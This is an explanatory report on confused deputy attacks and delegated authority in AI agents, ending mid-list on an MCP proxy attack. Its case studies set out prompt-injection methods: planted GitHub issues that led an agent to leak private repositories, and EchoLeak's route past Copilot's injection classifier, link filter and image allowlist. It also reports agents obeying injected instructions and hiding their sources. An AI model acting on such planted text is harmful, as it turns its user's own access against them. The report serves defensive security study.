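# Confused deputy attacks and the abuse of delegated identity in AI agents

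## What a confused deputy is and how an AI agent becomes one

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The attacker makes a request, and the program carries it out with its own permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break encryption. Researchers first described the problem in operating systems in the 1980s and later found it in web browsers. It now affects AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and triggers actions through software tools. An agent that sorts email or books travel holds its user's or operator's credentials, and some of the text that steers it comes from strangers.

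### The compiler at Tymshare

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page paper by Norm Hardy (1988). Hardy, an operating-system designer, told a "nearly true story" about events that had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. Customers were not supposed to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", a special permission to write to files in its home directory, SYSX.

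Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence, and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

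Hardy considered three obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. Or it could refuse to write only to (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

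The fault was hard to see because the output code had been correct when it was written. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence, and to notice this, someone would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's general rules didn't solve the problem either. Each clause that let programs open more files created holes in secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

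Tymshare's engineers then tried a more principled fix. They added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that switched between two authorities. The compiler could open the statistics file under its own licence and the debugging file under the customer's authority. If a customer named the billing file, the system would refuse to open it. This fixed the original problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Programs also held authority over things other than files, the new call did not obviously extend to those, and the changes spread through the system.

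Hardy traced the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". Its authority came partly from the customer who ran it and partly from its licence, and it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two it was using for a given write. He also noticed that the name of the file came from the customer while the permission to write to it came from the licence. The operating system combined the two without anyone having decided that they belonged together.

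### Principals, ambient authority and the formal definition

The term "principal" comes from this older literature and recurs in the debate about agents. It means a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises and can limit. The customer and the compiler were both principals at Tymshare.

A program has ambient authority when it can use a permission just by naming what it wants, without specifying which permission it is using. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) defines it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door decides whether to open for the person approaching. In Unix, for example, a program opens a file by giving its name and presents no credential. According to the paper, the compiler had proper access but used it for the wrong purpose, and a program under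 ambient authority cannot keep track of which permission goes with which purpose.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. Hardy preferred a design in which the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file would have none to give. Miller and colleagues pointed out that a program can still be confused if it holds several capabilities and tries each one until a request succeeds.

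Confused deputy attacks don't have to involve files. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), list cross-site request forgery as a common example. In that attack, a malicious web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is already logged in, such as a bank. The browser automatically attaches the login cookie, so the request looks to the bank like an ordinary instruction from its customer.

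Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a compact formal definition. Let a privilege be a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and a resource, such as writing to the billing file, and let $Priv(p)$ be the set of privileges that principal $p$ has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

1. $U$ lacks the privilege: $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$.
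2. $D$ has it: $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$.
3. $U$ sends a request to $D$.
4. $D$ exercises $(o, r)$ as a consequence of that request.

Malice plays no part in these conditions. A customer who typed the billing file's name by accident would have satisfied all four.

Read literally, though, the conditions also cover the compiler's ordinary work, because customers had no right to write to the statistics file either, and running the compiler caused it to write there. Gallo's answer is that $Priv(U)$ may include operations that a principal is entitled to cause, as well as those it may perform directly. Customers were entitled to cause a statistics entry but not the loss of the billing file. This fixes the definition, but much of the difficulty then lies in working out what each principal is entitled to cause. That list is short for a compiler, but for an agent that takes instructions in English it may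 be very long, and probably nobody has written it down.

Gallo also offers a version tied to the request. For each request, a principal selects a subset of its privileges, $C_0 \subseteq Priv(U)$. Suppose Bob may read and write a book but selects only writing. If his request leads the deputy to read the book, the deputy has exceeded $C_0$, even though Bob could have read it himself. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a follow-up, restates the definition in terms of a request's lineage, the chain of steps from the original request to the action. Every case under the older definition remains a case under the newer one, since a principal cannot select a privilege it does not have. The version tied to the request matters for agents because many act with the full permissions of the person they serve.

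### How an agent takes its instructions

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) uses a cooking assistant to illustrate how an agent works. A user asks the assistant to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. At each step, the language model receives the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and their results, and any notes stored from previous sessions, then produces the next action. The action may be a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request with concrete values, such as adding "tofu" to a shopping cart, which the surrounding software carries out. The result goes into the record, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete.

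The model chooses the action, but other software holds the credentials and carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the return of Hardy's problem to this separation. The user who asked for the task, the component that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. Agents can connect to a large and growing number of tools. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common protocol by which agents connect to tools and data.

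The model receives everything as text in one context, including recipes from websites the user has never heard of. This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and real systems such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the user's account, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

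Injection is hard to define exactly because users often want an agent to follow outside instructions. A cooking assistant, for example, should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an injection only if it comes from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An email telling a summarising agent to send all customer data to an outside address meets both conditions. The recipe meets only the first, because following it serves the user's task.

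Their payment card example shows how hard it is to draw the line. An assistant with groceries to buy reads a recipe page containing the words "use payment method ending in 9876" and pays with that card. They call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet their combined formula would allow the payment, because it permits actions prompted by an unauthenticated source whenever they serve the task, and they say that this purchase does.

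Hardy's compiler had a fixed slot for the file name, and a programmer could find the line of code that used it, but a language model has no such slot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this point by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no built-in distinction between the two, so the NCSC prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy". In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency says it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

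### How an agent gets access to an account

An injected instruction can do little harm if the agent has no power to act. Agents commonly get their power over a user's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account at another service without sharing a password. Before OAuth, people gave applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this practice. The application had to store the password and gained overly broad access to the account. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

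Suppose that Maya wants a scheduling agent to manage her Google calendar. OAuth gives each party a role. Maya is the resource owner and the agent's application is the client. Google runs the authorization server, which issues credentials, and also the resource server, which holds the calendar. In the most common version of the flow:

1. The application sends Maya's browser to the authorization server, along with its own identifier, a return address and the permissions it wants.
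2. The authorization server checks that she is Maya and shows her a consent screen listing those permissions.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the application with a short-lived code, which the application may use only once.
4. The application sends the code to the authorization server, proves its own identity if it has credentials to do so, and receives an access token.
5. The application presents the token with each request to the calendar. The resource server checks the token and, if it covers the request, answers.

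The access token takes the place of Maya's password. It expires after a limited time and carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions. Google's calendar scopes include one for viewing events, one for viewing and editing events on all of a user's calendars, and one for seeing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that meets their needs. A scheduling agent has to create meetings, so Maya's will probably request the scope for editing events.

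This is a great improvement on sharing passwords, but it settles most questions about access in advance. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor to the 2012 standard, describes a simplification in which the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token. If the token represents the access granted, the resource server only has to validate it. When the agent later asks to change a meeting, Google's server can confirm that the token is genuine and its scope includes editing, but the basic flow gives the server no information about whose words led to the request.

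Suppose a stranger sends Maya a calendar invitation. Its description contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to add an outside address as a guest to all of her meetings that week. Maya asks the agent what she has on tomorrow, and the agent reads the invitation along with her other events. If the model follows the instruction, it produces tool calls to edit the meetings, and the surrounding software attaches Maya's token to each call. Google's server accepts the calls because the token is valid and its scope covers the edits.

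This closely parallels the Tymshare case. The application presents a credential, so the authority is not ambient from Google's side, but it is ambient for the model, at least in the usual arrangement where the software adds the token automatically. The model specifies an event and an operation without selecting the authority used to act on them, just as the compiler specified a file.

### Four forms of the problem in agents

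People who write about AI agents use "confused deputy" for at least four situations. These situations differ in who lacks the authority and where the mistake happens, so fixing one may not fix the others.

The oldest pattern appears in a service-credential agent, which uses its own account to access other systems, whoever is asking. OAuth supports this with the client credentials grant, in which the application obtains a token for itself without a user's involvement. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee can't access the personnel database, but the agent can because it performs administrative tasks, so it answers. This requires no hidden text, and the employee may not know that the information is off limits. All four of Gallo's conditions hold, with the employee as $U$ and the agent as $D$. Siu and colleagues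 reserve the term "confused deputy" for this case and classify indirect prompt injection separately.

Maya's scheduling agent, by contrast, is a user-credential agent, which reaches other systems with the permissions of the user it serves, and the danger comes from a stranger's text. If $U$ is Maya, Gallo's first condition fails because she is allowed to edit her own calendar. The definition fits if $U$ is the stranger and the invitation counts as a request. The version of the definition tied to the request also fits, because Maya asked only what was on her calendar, so editing it was outside the privileges she had selected.

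Comparing an agent's permissions with its user's would catch the salary query but miss the calendar edits. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data after fetching a web page, explains that the traditional problem is uncertainty about which principal the deputy is serving, while in this kind of agent it is unclear what the principal wanted. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the second problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Most public discussion of prompt injection concerns this second form, as do many recorded attacks on working agents.

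A confused deputy can also arise in the system that issues tokens, before any model has read anything. The authorization server is itself a deputy, since it can grant access to Maya's calendar and an attacker cannot. The 2012 standard therefore contains several checks. The server must compare the return address in a request with one that the application registered. Otherwise, an attacker could send Maya a doctored link and have her authorization code delivered to an address the attacker chose. Hardt also recommends that the application attach a hard-to-guess value at the start of the flow and check it at the end, to stop cross-site request forgery. Similar errors have reappeared with agents, because many of them obtain tokens through intermediary servers. An MCP proxy, for example, can treat a user's old consent as approval for an attacker's application. These faults are in ordinary protocol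 code, so even a model that never obeyed an injected instruction would not prevent them.

The remaining form appears when agents pass work to one another. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which authority passes from a user to the program that finally acts. Surapani and colleagues divide it into layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, a main agent that plans the task, sub-agents that carry out pieces of it, and the tools at the end. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent without permission for an action can ask an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. This also happens in human organisations and conventional software, but the paper argues that language models are especially prone to it because their developers generally do not train them to question the authority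 of whoever is prompting them, which in this case is another program.

The damage depends on how much authority each party in the chain holds. In security engineering, attenuation means passing on less authority than one has. *Delegation Without Trust* lists a lack of attenuation as a separate threat, in which an attacker who takes over a sub-agent with a narrow job but broad permissions gains all of them.

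The forms can also combine. A stranger's email might lead Maya's scheduling agent to request payroll figures from her employer's finance agent, which runs under a company account, and attach them to a meeting invitation. The scheduling agent has used only permissions that Maya gave it, and the finance agent has answered a request from a colleague's software, but the invitation now contains figures that neither the stranger nor Maya had the right to read.

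## Attacks on working agents

An agent that uses a service credential can do harm without reading any hidden text. In spring 2026, for example, strangers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant for access.

### Meta's support assistant

Meta announced its AI support assistant in March 2026 as a way for Facebook and Instagram users to "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Some of those users could not log in to their accounts, so the assistant had to use Meta's authority on behalf of people whose identity Meta had not yet established.

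Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, posted on Telegram by pro-Iranian hackers, that shows how to take over an account through Meta's AI assistant. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where internet traffic comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker then started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it in one short message to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed the attacker to reset the password. Willison (2026) remarks in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that the trick barely counts as prompt injection.

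The attackers got past two checks. Their location looked plausible, and the verification code showed that they could read mail sent to the new address. Neither check established that the address belonged to the account's owner. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to compare the address the requester gave with the one on file. The system should have rejected the request but instead sent the attacker a password reset link.

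By Meta's account, the fault closely resembles the one at Tymshare. The assistant passed on an email address from the requester, much as the compiler passed on a file name, and the software behind it acted with authority the requester lacked. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) also calls the assistant a confused deputy, but says Meta appeared to have given the chatbot permission to change accounts without teaching it to verify who was asking. Meta would need to fix the recovery code if the first explanation is right, and the assistant if the second is. Meta's explanation is better informed because the company could inspect the code, but Meta also had reason to prefer blaming an ordinary bug over a mistake in how it deployed AI.

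Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, limited the damage. Meta wrote that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the account's owner had not turned on this protection. The hackers said their method failed against every account that used it, and Krebs on Security concluded that even codes sent by text message would probably have stopped the attack.

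The attackers defaced the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, also links the method to the takeover of the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account. Other attackers took short usernames to resell, which they valued at more than half a million dollars.

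In its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected by a breach that began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The filing doesn't specify whether the total includes people outside the United States. The total is better read as a maximum, although Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. In its Nebraska letter, Meta noted that some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts, and SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the Maine total.

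Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks, removed the faulty code path and cancelled outstanding reset links. It also made everyone who might have lost an account authenticate again. Before relaunching the tool, it promised to add the missing comparison of email addresses and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, attacks reportedly continued after the company announced that it had fixed the flaw. Limiting the assistant to the requester's own permissions would have stopped the attackers, but also prevented it from helping anyone who was locked out.

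### Private code in a public repository

A year earlier, a security company in Zurich had shown how an agent could leak private data while staying within its user's permissions. The demonstration used GitHub, where developers keep software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or comment, in a public repository. GitHub also publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with these projects. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server acts through the user's account, so an agent connected to it can also read the user's private repositories.

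For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers created a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. Acting as the attacker, they posted an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it to gather information about the project's author and publish it.

Next they acted as the owner, connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to the account and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the public project's open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

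GitHub's permission checks worked as designed. The agent was using the owner's access, which allowed it to read the private repositories and propose changes to the public one. The remaining safeguard was Claude Desktop's default of asking the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs argued that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls, but it gave no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as the researchers' suspicion.

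Nobody lost real data in the demonstration. GitHub's server had no faulty code to correct and had done what the user's agent asked, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server. The company proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that would limit the agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read issues in a public repository could not then open a private one. The rule would have blocked the demonstrated attack, but it would also prevent a developer from getting help with two related repositories in the same session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that the fix belongs outside GitHub.

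Three months later, GitHub (2025) began scanning the data that agents send to and from public repositories through the MCP server. The scan looks for secrets such as passwords and access tokens and is free for all users. Catching these leaks is important because a stolen token can give an attacker further access. But the scan would probably not have stopped the pull request in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad contains no password or token.

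### EchoLeak

An attacker can extract data through an agent's answer to its user, even if the agent publishes nothing. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found such a route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's data. Ravia (2025) explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the email, files and Teams chats that the employee can read and gives relevant passages to a language model. An attacker outside the company has no access to its Copilot but can email the employee. If Copilot retrieves that email for a later question, the attacker's text enters the model's context alongside the company's own documents.

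The attacker first has to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Copilot looks for passages related to the employee's question, so an email on one subject would be retrieved only occasionally. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections that claimed to cover many topics an employee might ask about, such as leave and onboarding. Each section repeated the same instructions. In the researchers' tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects.

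Microsoft had put several defences in the way, and the researchers got through each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier did not flag it.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter missed a less common way of writing the same link.
- The browser could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from another site on request, so it could pass data on to the attacker's server.

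The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and include it in the address of an image. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image and sent the information out as part of the request. One earlier version of the attack required the employee to click a link, and another required the employee to accept an invitation to a website, but the final version required neither. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so that Copilot would leave it out of its cited sources.

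Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack. The employee doesn't have to open the attacker's email or do anything unusual, but does have to use Copilot, so the term can mislead. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, explicitly assumes that the victim has Copilot enabled and consults it at least occasionally.

Copilot was already working within the employee's permissions. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that uses a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions whoever starts it. Tymshare's compiler had similar power. The comparison treats the email as the requester, although the employee typed the question. Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent.

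Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to install anything, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected them before the patch. Microsoft said no customer had been affected. It runs the service, so it is well placed to know, but outsiders can't easily confirm the claim.

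*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a user's Gmail and browse the web. A crafted email caused the agent to visit an attacker's address and send data from the inbox to it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the leak might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on an employer's computers.

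### Cline and the title of an issue

Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs, gave attackers a way to use a public comment to reach the software on developers' computers. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, built on Claude, to sort incoming issues on GitHub. A security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan found the weakness within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026).

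Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The software copied the issue's title into the model's prompt, and the agent had permission to run commands and edit files in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. In a test, the researcher wrote in the title that the agent needed to install a helper tool first. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline but led to a version controlled by an outsider. Installing the package ran the outsider's code before the model could inspect it.

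The agent had little authority of its own. Cline had restricted its GitHub token, and the only secret directly within reach was a key for Anthropic's service. The more valuable credentials belonged to a separate job that published a new test version of Cline every night. To reach them, an attacker could take the following steps:

1. Use the agent to run code in the issue-sorting job.
2. Fill the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub would then delete older entries to make room.
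3. Put altered files in the cache under the names that the nightly job expected.
4. Wait for the nightly job to load those files, run the attacker's code and expose the tokens it used for publishing.

The tokens for test versions could also publish the ordinary versions that most people used. Each service acted within its rules. GitHub let a job write to a cache it had permission to change, and a software registry would accept a release because the token was valid. No step after the first depended on deceiving a language model. An agent with only the permissions of the person who filed the issue could not have run code inside Cline's project.

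The researcher reproduced the first step in a private copy of the project, where Claude ran the planted code every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a substantive reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-sorting agent that day, stopped using the cache in jobs that held publishing credentials and began replacing its tokens. On 11 February it told him that it had revoked every old token and found no unauthorised releases.

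Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the token it should have deleted to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version differed from the previous one only in an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. Its extensions for code editors, which most of the warnings had concerned, were unaffected, according to Plushcap's *Post-mortem*.

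It is uncertain whether the attacker began with an issue title. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly jobs failed in a way that matched a cache-poisoning tool that adnanthekhan had written and released. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. He also only presumed that the person who published version 2.3.0 had exploited the same flaw. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* states the connection as fact.

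The number in that headline comes from the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered package, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of machines, because one person may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the package had an effect but doesn't show how large it was.

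People also disagreed about the harm. Cline stressed that OpenClaw was a legitimate project and the attacker had delivered no malicious code. In *Postmortem*, skybrian (2026), who shared the company's account, objected that installing OpenClaw did not seem benign. The objection is reasonable, since the release put an agent with broad access on developers' computers without their consent. The attacker could also have used the same token to distribute something much worse.

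Cline later switched to OpenID Connect for publishing to npm. The publishing job now proves its identity to the registry each time, so the project no longer has to store a long-lived token that someone could steal.

### Instructions from a genuine service

Meta's attackers, the people who planted the issues and the sender of the EchoLeak email were all outsiders. In December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro found instructions to his agent in replies from Alibaba Cloud, the company whose service the agent was supposed to be using. He described the episode on a Chinese forum, and The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on his evidence and the company's response.

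A developer's agent had been running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, queries to several services began to fail. Some replies contained a long block of English text with instructions for the agent to send back information before it could continue. The requested information was the developer's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address, the location of the project's code, the agent's current task, its operating instructions and a list of its tools.

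The cloud account's credentials did not cover most of this information. An agent had to use its access to the developer's own computer to answer, reading configuration files and other local settings. That access is ambient, meaning that the agent needs no separate credential to look up a login name. Alibaba Cloud had no right to read that name.

The developer checked the source by repeating the requests with a separate program, and the replies carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. His computer held no additional certificate that would have let someone intercept and alter the traffic. The text appeared only when a request included the exact string that identifies the official tool. He ran these tests on a single machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such responses.

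The company called them a security measure. It said a high rate of requests from an agent had triggered an abuse detection system, which blocked the requests and asked for details of the environment they were running in. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text in reply to a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account in some way, but neither side has established this.

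The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company has not disclosed whether it received any. It promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse and to stop returning them as prompts.

This case exposes a gap in the definition of injection that Siu and colleagues use, which requires the instruction to come from a source the system has not authenticated. If a valid certificate counts as authentication, Alibaba Cloud's text was not an injection. But the developer had authorised the company only to answer his queries, not to direct his agent to search his computer. Authenticating a sender therefore doesn't establish what the sender is entitled to ask for. A confused deputy can arise without malice, so the company's motive doesn't settle whether this was one.

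### How often attacks happen

Only the Meta and Cline cases had known victims. Invariant Labs leaked data from its own test account, Microsoft reported no attacks on customers through EchoLeak, and nobody has shown that an agent complied with Alibaba Cloud's request. Neither of the two harmful cases clearly shows harm from indirect prompt injection, because Meta's attackers made their requests openly and the role of an issue title in the theft of Cline's token is an inference. None of the five cases is a confirmed theft of a victim's private data through hidden instructions, although researchers have repeatedly shown that such thefts are possible.

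*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks that separate research teams demonstrated within about ten days in July 2026. In one, which used no hidden text, Manifold Security showed that a malicious browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome required a click before starting certain built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had made it, so another extension could forge one. In October, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on Amazon's platform for business agents, summarised in ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). A prompt to one public agent exposed credentials that gave access to every other agent on the platform in the same account and region.

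The number of such reports reflects how active researchers are more than how much risk an ordinary user faces. For instance, the AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) entry reproduces Invariant Labs' account of its own demonstration, so it would be wrong to count it as an attack with a victim. Security companies also have a reason to publicise flaws that their products address, as both Invariant Labs and Aim Labs did.

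Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is some evidence of intent and investment, but it doesn't show how often the tools work or how many people they have harmed.

The available reports cover different things. Meta counted people whose accounts an outsider had probably entered, StepSecurity counted downloads of one package, and Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak concerned one flaw in one product. None includes a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of times they read hostile text, so the reports cannot be combined into a rate.

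Successful attacks may also be hard to notice. In the GitHub demonstration, the records would show the owner's agent opening a pull request from the owner's account, which is normal. ShadowLeak could bypass an employer's monitoring altogether. Even Meta, which controlled both the assistant and the accounts, took more than six weeks to discover an attack that changed people's passwords. It discovered the attack on the same day that instructions were spreading on Telegram. The small number of confirmed victims of hidden instructions could therefore mean that attacks are rare or that many go undetected.

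## The view that OAuth and its extensions are enough

The attacks on Meta and Cline involved ordinary security failures, an unchecked email address in the first case and a token that Cline failed to revoke in the second. Failures like these support the view that agents need no new model of access. On this view, OAuth and related standards already contain the right tools, but developers apply them unevenly.

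Tabata (2026) makes this case in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the Model Context Protocol. An agent may use many servers, each relying on a different authorization server, and may keep working long after its user has left. But businesses have run background jobs and delegated access between systems for years. OAuth already has refresh tokens, which let an application get new access tokens without the user, and step-up authorization, which lets it request more permissions when a task needs them. Tabata expects agents to make these patterns more common and thinks organisations should apply established practice consistently.

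The foundation has an interest in presenting its own protocol as sound. Still, many companies already run this infrastructure, so they could adopt a fix within OAuth without replacing their access systems.

### Earlier confused deputies that new checks stopped

Engineers have dealt with confused deputies before without requiring the deputy to work out what its user wanted. In cross-site request forgery, the deputy is the browser. A malicious page exploits a visitor's login at another site, such as a bank, by making the browser send a request there. Web developers found two main defences. The bank can put a random value in each of its own forms and reject any request that arrives without it. The malicious page can't read the bank's form, so it can't supply the value. Browsers later added a cookie setting, SameSite, that tells them to leave the login cookie off most requests that another site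 starts.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced a version of the problem among its business customers. Suppose a company sells a service that analyses cloud spending. Each customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account, and lets the analysis company use it. An attacker signs up as a customer but gives the name of someone else's role. The analysis company has permission to use that role, so AWS grants it access, and it shows the victim's data to the attacker.

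AWS's remedy is the external ID. The analysis company assigns every customer a unique identifier and sends that identifier whenever it asks to use a role on the customer's behalf. The victim's role accepts only requests that carry the victim's identifier. When the attacker names the victim's role, the analysis company sends the attacker's identifier, and AWS refuses the request. The identifier doesn't have to be secret, because the attacker can't choose which one the company sends.

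Hardy's compiler could not indicate to the operating system on whose behalf it was writing a file. The external ID provides that information, but it protects only customers who add the condition to their roles, just as the random value protects only websites that check it.

### The MCP proxy attack

A similar fault appeared in MCP. An MCP client is the part of an agent's application that connects to MCP servers. There are too many clients and servers to register every client by hand with every service. Dynamic client registration lets a client register itself when it first connects, but few established services offer it. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers it tested did.

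Many companies therefore put a proxy in between. The proxy is an MCP server that has registered once, by hand, with the company's existing authorization server. It lets MCP clients register with it dynamically and then passes their requests on under its own identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the official security guide, lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

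- The proxy uses one static client ID for all of its dealings with the outside service.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- After a user's first approval, the outside service's authorization server sets a cookie that records consent for that client ID.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client before sending the user on to the outside service.

Suppose Maya connects her scheduling agent to a project-planning service through such a proxy. The attack then takes eight steps:

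1. Maya logs in through the proxy and approves its access to the planning service.
2. The planning service's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser that records this consent.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a return address under the attacker's control, and sends Maya a link that starts an authorization request for that client.
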